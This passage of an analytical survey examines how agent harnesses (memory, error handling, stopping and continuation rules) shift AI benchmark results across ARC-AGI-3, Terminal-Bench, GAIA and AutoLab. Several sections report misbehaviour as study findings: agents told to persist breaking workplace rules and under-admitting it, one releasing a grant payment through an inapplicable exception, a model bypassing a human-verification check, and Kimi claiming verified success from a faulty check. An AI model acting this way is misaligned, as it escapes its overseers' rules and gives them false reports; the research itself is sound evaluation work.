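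The same problem affects comparisons between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The official leaderboard uses only the semi-private games, so the two scores differ in both harness and tasks.

There is also no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. In April 2026, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the official harness. But in its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on the public games.

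#### Forgetting or misunderstanding

Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays and reasoning records of GPT-5.5 (official score 0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%) in the standard harness. ARC Prize attributed the failures to weaknesses in the models. Most often, a model identified what a key did but failed to turn that observation into a rule for the whole game. GPT-5.5 in particular kept reconsidering what type of game it was playing and did not commit to a plan, even when it had described the right idea.

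A harness that deletes the model's reasoning after every move would produce similar behaviour, because the model would lose any idea it had not written in its visible reply. GPT-5.5's low score may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model. ARC Prize based its description of GPT-5.5's reasoning on separate runs that asked for more explicit explanations, because the model returned no reasoning in the standard test.

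Other failures come from misunderstanding rather than forgetting. In one game, Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did but still passed the opening level. It kept this mistaken theory in the next level, where the theory no longer worked. Better memory would not have corrected this error and might have helped preserve it.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its provider's memory features

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested both kinds of harness itself on the semi-private games, so the doubts about different tasks and about OpenAI's role as tester don't arise. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the comparison. In the "Standard" harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

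ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score in the Standard harness | Score in the Provider Adapter harness | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
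| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's summary gives the best score in each harness, 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the difference ranges from about 36 percentage points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort.

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter harness. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game at each move, which it does better with more effort, while a model that still has its reasoning can continue from there. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every setting. At max effort, the run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that when Astra solved a game at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used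 49% fewer tokens in total.

In the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps the model wrote more of its thinking into the visible reply when it had no private reasoning, and the harness then preserved that thinking. ARC Prize does not explain the result. Its testing policy specifies one run per score, so chance may have contributed to this result and to the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores. But chance could hardly account for the gap of more than 35 points between the two harnesses at every level of effort.

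#### What Astra did with its notes

A score of 62.7% is still far above what any model had achieved in the standard harness a few months earlier. Astra's notes help explain it. ARC Prize observed that the model developed a shorthand for each game to record object positions, rules and unfinished plans. For example, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

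A model that writes good notes can therefore make up for losing some of the information a harness discards. This supports the objection that stronger models will take over some of the harness's functions. But Astra scored much higher when it didn't have to rely on notes, so evidently either its notes left out something useful or writing them took effort away from the game.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which the model could run code and save files. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat, a third to predict how the patrols would move, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Saved programs like these let the model reuse a rule without working it out again. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had neither a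 code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

#### Whether the standard harness had changed

Comparing Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% assumes that the standard harness stayed the same between July and September. ARC Prize's descriptions neither confirm nor rule this out. According to the April instructions to the model, its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI found that the model could see its earlier notes until truncation removed them. In September, ARC Prize wrote that the model could carry its chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning the whole game.

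These could be three descriptions of the same software. If the software did change, the change could matter, because notes that last for a whole game would be more useful than notes that eventually fall out of the window. ARC Prize's September report does not mention a change or the limit of 175,000 characters. The harness may have contributed to the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, but the rise is too large to attribute to such a change with any confidence. A change in the software would not affect the comparison between Astra's two sets of scores, because ARC Prize produced both with the same model for the same report.

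### The dispute over which harness should count

ARC Prize uses a minimal harness for two main reasons. First, if every model has the same simple interface, differences between scores are easier to attribute to the models. Second, ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and believes that a future system with this ability should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to keep.

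ARC Prize also worries that scores obtained with an elaborate harness measure the ingenuity of its designers. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses based on three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its history of moves, so it did not have to keep every grid in its context window. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% with this harness in a variant of the game TR87, but was 0.0% with and without it in the game BP35.

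ARC Prize takes this contrast as evidence that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to new tasks. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had built their harness for, so the result also supports the claim that a harness can raise a score from zero to near-complete success, even in a game its designers had not seen. In BP35, the score stayed at zero with the same harness. ARC Prize chose these two games to illustrate the contrast, so they do not show how common either outcome is.

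OpenAI replies that the official harness did not match the way people use its models. OpenAI trains them to reason privately between actions. ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning in the conversation, and when the conversation grows too long, they summarise it and continue. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore puts the model in a situation OpenAI did not train it for. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use tests that keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations.

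The argument is convincing where a test is meant to predict what a user will get. It is weaker as a general rule for comparisons, because each company could then ask for the settings that suit its own model. OpenAI also gains commercially if evaluators adopt its interface. But the plain harness isn't neutral either, because deleting private reasoning between moves harms a model that depends on it much more than one that writes its plans into the visible reply. The deletion also puts models in a different position from the human testers, who could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

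François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's case, The Decoder reports. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also notes that it is unclear whether the test was fair, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

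Chollet's distinction matters because a harness made for the public games can reach almost any score. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists public-game scores of 100% for a system by NVIDIA and 95.5% for one called Prime Agent, both reported by their makers. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games, so the same objection doesn't apply to the gains that OpenAI and ARC Prize measured. But whether to credit those gains to the model or to the system around it is an open question.

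In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result and label each with its harness. The Standard score compares models when each has only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer intended. The label has become more important as scores have risen. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's results show that a model with a score near 100% can score below 63%, or even below 20%, when it has only its notes.

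## Retries, error messages and rules for ending a run

An agent with a complete record of its work can still fail because of how its harness handles errors. For example, a program may crash, a command may hang, or the model may leave out part of a tool request. Retrying helps only if the model sees the error, the run continues, and the model then does something different. The earlier retry calculations mostly relied on these conditions, but they often don't hold in real harnesses.

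### The same models in different harnesses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses that accept models from any developer: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. That makes 22 pairings of a model with a harness. Each pairing worked through three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations:

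- TUA-Bench, 120 general tasks at the command line, with a limit of 40 minutes each
- ALE-CLI, 99 tasks from professional work, most with a limit of two hours
- Terminal-Bench 4, 63 difficult command-line tasks, with a limit of eight hours each

Most harnesses kept their default rules for memory, time limits and stopping. PI, the most minimal of the four, gives the model only four tools on the command-line benchmarks. openJiuwen is a toolkit for building agents, so Li and colleagues assembled a coding agent from its components.

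Terminal-Bench 4 gives no partial credit. The table shows the share of its tasks that each pairing solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | not tested |
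| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | not tested |

Claude scored 57.1% with OpenHands and 30.2% with PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2% with OpenHands and 60.3% with PI. An evaluator using only OpenHands would put Claude ahead by about 8 percentage points, while one using only PI would put GPT-6 Astra ahead by about 30.

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs. By a rough calculation, if a model were equally good in both harnesses, chance would typically produce a gap of no more than five or six tasks out of 63. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, but it could explain why GPT-6 Astra solved seven more. Claude's lower score in PI did not come from spending less, since its runs there cost about $20 per task, compared with $13 in OpenHands.

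Models did not always score highest in their developer's own harness. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but not on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex, although its Codex scores were only 2 to 5 points below its best. OpenAI's request that outside testers include a Codex run is therefore reasonable for a baseline, but an OpenAI model may score higher in another harness.

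For four of the five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The exception was Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, which did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved eight tasks in openJiuwen that it failed in DeepSeek Harness, its next-best harness, and failed one that it solved in DeepSeek Harness. Each task was run only once, so some of those eight differences may be due to chance.

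The harnesses differ in their tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their design cannot isolate the effect of any single component. The scores show that the harness affected Claude's performance, but only the logs of individual runs contain clues about what made the difference.

### Errors that never reach the model

One pair of runs clearly shows the role of an error message. Kimi had to use the image editor GIMP to move the text in an image to the left. In both PI and openJiuwen, it wrote a GIMP script without the command that closes the program, so GIMP finished its work and then waited indefinitely for more input.

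PI puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one, and Kimi did not set one. The command never returned, so the model received no further text, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image and a score of zero.

In openJiuwen, Kimi's first two attempts crashed. After receiving the error messages, Kimi moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt hung, as in PI, but openJiuwen stops commands after 300 seconds and reports a timeout. Kimi then worked out that its script did not close GIMP. It found that the hung command had already written the image, checked the result pixel by pixel and finished in 11 minutes with full marks.

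The harness reported only that there was a fault, and Kimi diagnosed it. The failure in PI therefore does not show that Kimi cannot recover from a hung command. The success was partly luck, because the command had saved the image before it hung.

The same thing happened in 34 of the 915 runs (about 4%) that five models made in PI on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4. How often this kind of silence occurs depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did well in such a bare harness.

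Li and colleagues studied how models respond when they see an error, using ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Each pair used the same model and task, with one run in OpenHands and the other in PI. The runs contained 192 signs of failure that the model could have acted on, and in 180 cases it responded without any prompting from the harness. In 133 of these, it diagnosed the problem or repaired the specific fault, and this worked 116 times. On these tasks at least, the harness mainly needs to return the failure in a form the model can use, rather than fix the error or plan the recovery.

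#### When there is no error to pass back

Crashes and timeouts are easy to report, but an agent can also produce a wrong result that triggers no error. Whether it catches the mistake then depends on how it checks its own work. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, and at the end of 35 of them it reported that it had verified every requirement.

One of these tasks was to design the chip of a simple game console so that its simulated video output matched a reference picture exactly. The agent did not have the reference, so it had to build its own check. In openJiuwen, Kimi first made real repairs that reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then brought the mismatch to zero by comparing one frame of the video with a different frame of its own model, and took this as proof of a perfect match.

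openJiuwen has a safeguard for such cases. Before a run ends, it asks the model to check all the requirements again. Kimi spent seven more turns doing so, but it used the same faulty comparison and again reported success. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440 and gave no credit. In DeepSeek Harness, the same model removed the actual defect and passed.

The request to check again appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4. It led to extra testing but didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read. Such a request gives the model another turn but no new information about what is wrong.

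### Runs that end too early

Some harnesses include a stuck detector, which ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. OpenHands' detector ended 55 runs in the comparison, and only one of them scored above zero.

In 48 of these runs, Kimi had repeatedly sent a request to edit a file without including the new text. On a task to repair a payment system, it had worked out a complete design but then sent the same incomplete request four times, and the detector stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. Kimi passed with the same design in PI and openJiuwen. The OpenHands result alone would be poor evidence that Kimi could not repair the system, because the run ended over the format of a tool request.

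A stuck detector makes sense because an agent that repeats itself can waste hours and a lot of money. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the detector, but returning a clear error about the missing text and warning the model before ending the run. They also note that Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing a new file and editing an existing one.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle a reply that hits the limit on output length. PI ends the run, OpenHands continues, and openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to go on. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Some of those 48 might already have earned partial credit before they were interrupted, so resuming saved at most 48 from a zero. Resuming was decisive in two of the six pairs of runs that compared Kimi in openJiuwen and PI in detail.

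A lost connection can count as a failure of the agent. In 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench 4 runs in the PI harness, an error in the data stream from the model's provider cut off a reply, and Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures. They treat this as a weakness of the harness, which could have recovered from the interruption. Kimi's score of 11.1% in PI therefore partly reflects how PI handles broken connections.

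### Continuing after the model stops

In a simple loop, a run also ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, even if most of the budget is left. This reply may contain a claim that the task is finished or that further progress is impossible.

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) measured what happens when the harness prompts the model to continue. They tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on a benchmark of 41 computer-security tasks. Each run had a budget of 2,000 turns, with one model reply per turn. Under the benchmark's original rule, a stop response ended 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's before the budget ran out.

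Each task has 16 goals of increasing difficulty, and software checks which ones the agent has reached. Kang and colleagues report coverage, the share of goals that a model reaches in at least one of three runs, averaged over tasks. Reaching the hardest goal counts as full coverage. For their main comparison, they chose 21 tasks on which a stronger model had reached the hardest goal, so the tasks were known to be solvable.

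In the simplest alternative, the harness sent a fixed request to keep working after every stop response. When the record reached 850,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. In a more elaborate method, the harness also wrote a new summary whenever at least four of the last 20 replies were stop responses, and it instructed the model to record any judgement that a goal was impossible as an unproven conclusion.

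| What the harness does | Coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Coverage, MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run at the first stop response | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Asks the model to continue, with summaries | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Also marks judgements of impossibility as unproven | 41.7% | not tested |
| Also writes a summary when stop responses cluster | 47.0% | not tested |
| Makes both further changes | 51.8% | 67.0% |

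Simply continuing the run accounts for most of the gain for both models. MiMo's coverage rose from 32.4% to 53.3% with continuation and summaries, and to 67.0% when the harness also marked judgements of impossibility as unproven and summarised at clusters of stops. The second increase can't be credited to the marking alone, because Kang and colleagues separated the two changes only for DeepSeek. For that model, marking judgements as unproven without the additional summaries gave lower coverage than plain continuation. With three runs per task, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The combined method's advantage for DeepSeek also disappeared when the harness summarised at 250,000 tokens.

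#### From no success to some

When runs ended at the first stop response, neither DeepSeek nor MiMo reached the hardest goal on any of the 21 tasks, in 63 runs per model. With the full method, DeepSeek reached it on two tasks and MiMo on five.

OpenAI's claim describes this kind of change. The model and the tasks stayed the same. The harness only kept the run going and changed how the model summarised its work, without giving hints about how to solve the tasks. However, the score for the hardest goal stayed at zero on the remaining 19 and 16 tasks, so those models may lack the skill or may need yet another setup.

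The longer runs also used much more computation. For DeepSeek, the average cost per run rose from $0.21 with the original rule to $2.82 with the full method, about 13 times as much. An evaluator could have spent that money on more short runs and might have seen some successes. Kang and colleagues did not compare their method with an equally expensive set of short runs.

A comparison on other tasks suggests that continuing a run is a better use of the budget than starting over. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 134 tasks from ByteDance's Seed team, each designed to occupy an agent for at least 12 hours. On 17 of the tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in one continuous 12-hour run. When the researchers split the same time into six separate two-hour runs and kept the best result, the average was 36.1. The model kept its files and could learn from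 earlier feedback in the continuous run, but it started from nothing in each short one.

#### Diminishing returns

Asking a model to continue becomes less effective as the run goes on. Under plain continuation, DeepSeek reached an average of 1.57 new goals in turns 101 to 200, but only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. Over the same period, stop responses, which take no action, grew from 1% to 42% of its turns.

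After the first cluster of stop responses, the models rarely made further progress before the next summary or the end of the run. DeepSeek made none in 96.1% of cases, and MiMo made none in 99.6%. Runs in which the harness responded with a new summary went further on average, so at least some of the models' apparent limits depended on the text in the context window.

The first stop response was a much weaker sign. Among runs that continued past it, 46% of DeepSeek's and 54% of MiMo's later reached at least one more goal. An evaluator who ends every run at the first stop response will therefore often miss goals the agent would have reached. This will rarely happen if the evaluator waits for repeated stops within the same context.

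### Doing something different

A model may repeat its mistake even when the harness returns the error and lets the run continue. In the matched pairs that Li and colleagues examined, repetition made up 11% of the responses to failure in runs that failed and 1% in runs that passed. That difference rests on only 11 repetitions, seven of them in a single run. It also doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because a model may repeat itself when it has run out of ideas on a hard task.

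Every time a model changed its whole strategy, the change resolved the failure, but this happened only 16 times. The models also chose when to switch, so the success rate may partly reflect switches made when an alternative was already apparent.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus on tasks that combine a graphical desktop with the command line. One task required evidence from a program that analyses network traffic. When the model ran in Claude Code, a dialog window stopped responding. The model recognised this but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps, and scored 0.59 out of 1.

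Ma and colleagues then ran the task in a harness of their own, built around Claude Code. It divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model:

- A manager keeps a list of what the agent has done and what is missing, and sets the next subtask.
- An executor carries out that subtask, starting with an empty context.
- An auditor inspects the result but may not change it.

After the dialog window failed, the list recorded the failed interaction and the missing evidence. Later executors no longer had the old attempts in their context, so nothing there led them back to the broken window. They went straight to the missing evidence, and the score rose to 0.92.

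On six of 17 tasks involving computer games, this harness raised Qwen's score from 0.04 or less in Claude Code to between 0.30 and 0.92. Tasks with very low scores tend to score higher on a second run anyway, so part of the rise may be chance. But the score fell by no more than 0.12 on the six tasks where the new harness did worse, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such large rises and such small falls.

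Again, the gain took more tokens, with Qwen using about three times as many per game task as it did in Claude Code. The harness also combined fresh contexts, a separate record and independent checks, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding repetition.

#### Verdicts that carry over

Kang and colleagues found that 83% of DeepSeek's continued runs and 49% of MiMo's had at least one summary containing a statement that some goal was impossible. DeepSeek stopped again after an average of 66 turns when a summary contained such a statement, and after 116 when it did not.

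Models were sometimes wrong when they declared a goal impossible. DeepSeek later reached the goal in 43 such cases, and MiMo in 18. But DeepSeek reached only 10.6% of the goals it had declared impossible, versus 21.8% of comparable goals in runs without that declaration.

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm. It counted only success after the verdict in runs that had one, but success at any time in the others. Verdicts of impossibility are also more likely in runs that are already going badly. In the tests on DeepSeek, relabelling the verdicts helped only when combined with more frequent summaries, which is another reason for caution.

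#### When new ways of continuing do not help

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of keeping an agent working for 12 hours. Their standard harness already prevented the agent from ending a run early and restarted it after a crash, so, unlike Kang and colleagues, they did not compare continuing with stopping.

In one variant, the agent wrote down a goal at the start and could mark it as complete only after checking the result. The other, known as a Ralph loop, repeatedly started a new session with an empty context. In each session, the agent read and updated a progress file, and the harness added the grader's feedback to the file before the next session began. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each worked on 14 tasks, usually with three runs per task and method.

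| Way of continuing | GPT-5.5, average score | Tasks against standard | GPT-5.4, average score | Tasks against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 42.6 | | 26.1 | |
| Written goal | 43.1 | 7 higher, 6 lower, 1 equal | 31.8 | 8 higher, 6 lower |
| New sessions with a progress file | 43.4 | 9 higher, 5 lower | 27.6 | 9 higher, 5 lower |

GPT-5.5's averages hardly changed. GPT-5.4's average rose almost 6 points with a written goal, but only about 1 point if two tasks are excluded. When a harness already keeps the agent working, changing how it does so seems to help little on average.

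The averages hide large differences on single tasks. On a task that involved designing server software, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 in the standard harness and 54.2 with a written goal. In a more elaborate harness, with new sessions and a progress file, it averaged 0.0 over three runs. An evaluator who had used only that harness would have recorded three failures on a task where the same model could earn more than half the points.

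GPT-5.5 also did worse with new sessions on five tasks. Its score fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on a task that required writing a compiler, and from 75.1 to 58.6 on a long mathematical proof. Zhu and colleagues do not explain these losses. Large, connected pieces of work may suffer when each new session has to reconstruct them from a short file, as the earlier discussion of handovers suggests.

### Persistence and broken rules

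A message that tells a model to continue can restart a model that was right to stop as well as one that gave up too soon. Li and colleagues report that on one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a check meant for humans and asked the user to complete it. This ended the run with a score of zero in PI and DeepSeek Harness, but in openJiuwen a generic "continue" message led the model to get past the check itself and earn full marks.

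*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents persist when they should stop. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, the agent can fully complete its assignment only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one, while the people who could sign are away. The correct response is to do what the rules allow, then stop and report.

The researchers tested 12 openly available models with and without persistence, for a total of 13,968 runs including control conditions. In the persistent condition, the harness's general instructions and an added sentence told the agent to see the task through. If the agent stopped before finishing, the harness sent it a message to continue, up to six times. Each message was labeled as not coming from the user.

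| Where the agent finds the rule | Rule broken without persistence | Rule broken with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke rules in documents in 64.9% of runs without persistence and 89.7% with it, while GLM 5.3 broke them in only 1.0% even with persistence. Lee and colleagues ran all the models in a single harness and tested none of the leading proprietary ones. The scenarios also force a choice between the task and the rule, so the rates do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

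In one scenario about paying out a research grant, the small model Gemma 4 12B stopped and correctly reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second message to continue, it released the money through an exception that it had just noted was for payments returned by a bank. When the user stated the same rule directly, the model followed it through all six messages.

Ignorance of the rules explains very little of this. With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of rules in documents came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. The repeated messages don't explain all of it either. In the pairs of runs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, half of the violations occurred before the harness had sent any such message, so the initial instruction to finish the task was enough in those cases.

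An evaluator can mistake such behaviour for improved performance. A grader that checks only whether the agent completed the assignment would give the unauthorised payment full marks and mark down the run that stopped correctly. The agent's own report is not a reliable way to catch violations. In a sample of violations that occurred only with persistence, the six models with the most violations each admitted breaking the rule in fewer than half of their reports. Lee and colleagues therefore based their scores on the tools' logs and the state of the files and accounts after each run.

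## How often the harness changes the result

Many of the large gaps described so far come from tests that depend heavily on what the harness supplies. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Astra's scores differed by more than 35 points, reward a player who remembers earlier experiments. These cases show that a harness can decide a result, but estimating how often it does also requires comparisons that found little difference.

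### Comparisons that found little difference

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, the model first generates advice on strategy, then generates several actions in parallel and rates them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics have asked whether ReAct and Triframe understate the abilities of models whose developers have put a lot of work into their own harnesses. In February 2026, METR therefore compared ReAct with Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for OpenAI's GPT-5.

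METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To judge whether a difference between harnesses could be due to chance, it used a bootstrap, which meant resampling the results at random many times and repeating the comparison on each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the result favoured neither harness. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in 14.5%, so the result leaned towards Triframe but was not statistically significant.

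When METR raised Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why the developers' harnesses did no better. Judging from the logs, the reason may be that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In several runs of one task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its limited queries by running a script that didn't print the answers.

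These results don't prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR was checking its own method, and it thinks minor changes to Claude Code and Codex, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found similarly small differences in scores but large ones in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most the equivalent of four tasks. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero only for the largest gap. But tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If an evaluator set a tight token budget, such a difference in token use could lead to a difference in scores.

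### Comparisons with large differences

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. He registered his hypotheses in advance and compared three harnesses:

- ReAct
- a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles
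- a harness in which the model writes a full plan first and then carries it out with a fresh prompt

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code the testing software could not read. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 22. The errors mainly affected the two structured harnesses, so counting them understates those harnesses' advantage. But excluding them may change the mix of questions, since some questions triggered the error more often than others.

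The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct used a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Those two gave Opus a similar advantage over ReAct, so the tools may explain much of that advantage. But they can't explain every result in the study. With the same tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the three roles. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, scored only 23% on the easier questions when it planned first, clearly below its results in both other harnesses.

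Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the software errors excluded, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. A stronger model may need less help from the harness on tasks it finds easy, but as much as a weaker model does on tasks near its limit.

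*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as collecting documents, reviewing cases against a policy and repairing software. A program checked the final files and gave partial credit for each requirement met. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a difference of 39.2 points.

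Each combination ran only once per task. Comparing the highest and lowest of seven scores exaggerates the typical effect, because chance contributes to both extremes. A single weak harness can also account for much of the range. Six of the ten models scored lowest in Nanobot, and without it the range for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.3.

Opus 4.5's rise on CORE-Bench was larger than any of these, but part of it came from corrected tasks and grading.

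### Two studies of the same benchmark

Two teams used AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long engineering and research tasks, to compare harnesses. One found very large effects, and the other found very small ones.

Each AutoLab task starts with a working but inefficient solution, which the agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve. Where the aim is speed, the score is

½ × log(*b*/*m*) / log(*b*/*r*),

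limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here *b* is the running time of the starting solution, *r* that of a solution written by a human expert, and *m* that of the agent's. An agent that makes no improvement gets 0, and one that equals the expert gets 0.5. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds, which gives a score of about 0.93. It took 44 rounds of changing and measuring the program.

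*Autolab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in three harnesses on 25 of its tasks, three times each. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in pi-mono, a lightweight harness, and 0.64 in a modified version of mini-swe-agent. The ranking also changed with the harness. GPT-5.4 led in pi-mono with 0.50, against 0.21 to 0.27 for the other three models, but scored lower than Kimi in the modified mini-swe-agent.

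The original mini-swe-agent was built for short software repairs, and models in it tended to submit their work too soon. The researchers added instructions to keep optimising and not to submit the first version that passed. They did not try the same instructions in pi-mono, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from that of the software. Kimi cost $0.40 per run in pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-swe-agent. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how long each harness encourages a model to keep working.

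*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on all 36 tasks, again with three runs each. Each model ran in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its developer's own harness, which for Opus is Claude Code. The best score out of three runs never differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5's was 0.019 higher. Opus came first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third in every comparison.

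The table shows how the comparisons differ in size. The last two rows use AutoLab's scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks and runs | Largest difference for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2 models, 2 harnesses each | METR's own suite | Not significant |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 tasks | 8 points |
| Starace | 5 models, 3 harnesses | 139 questions, 3 attempts each | 28 points on the harder questions, or 20 with errors counted as wrong |
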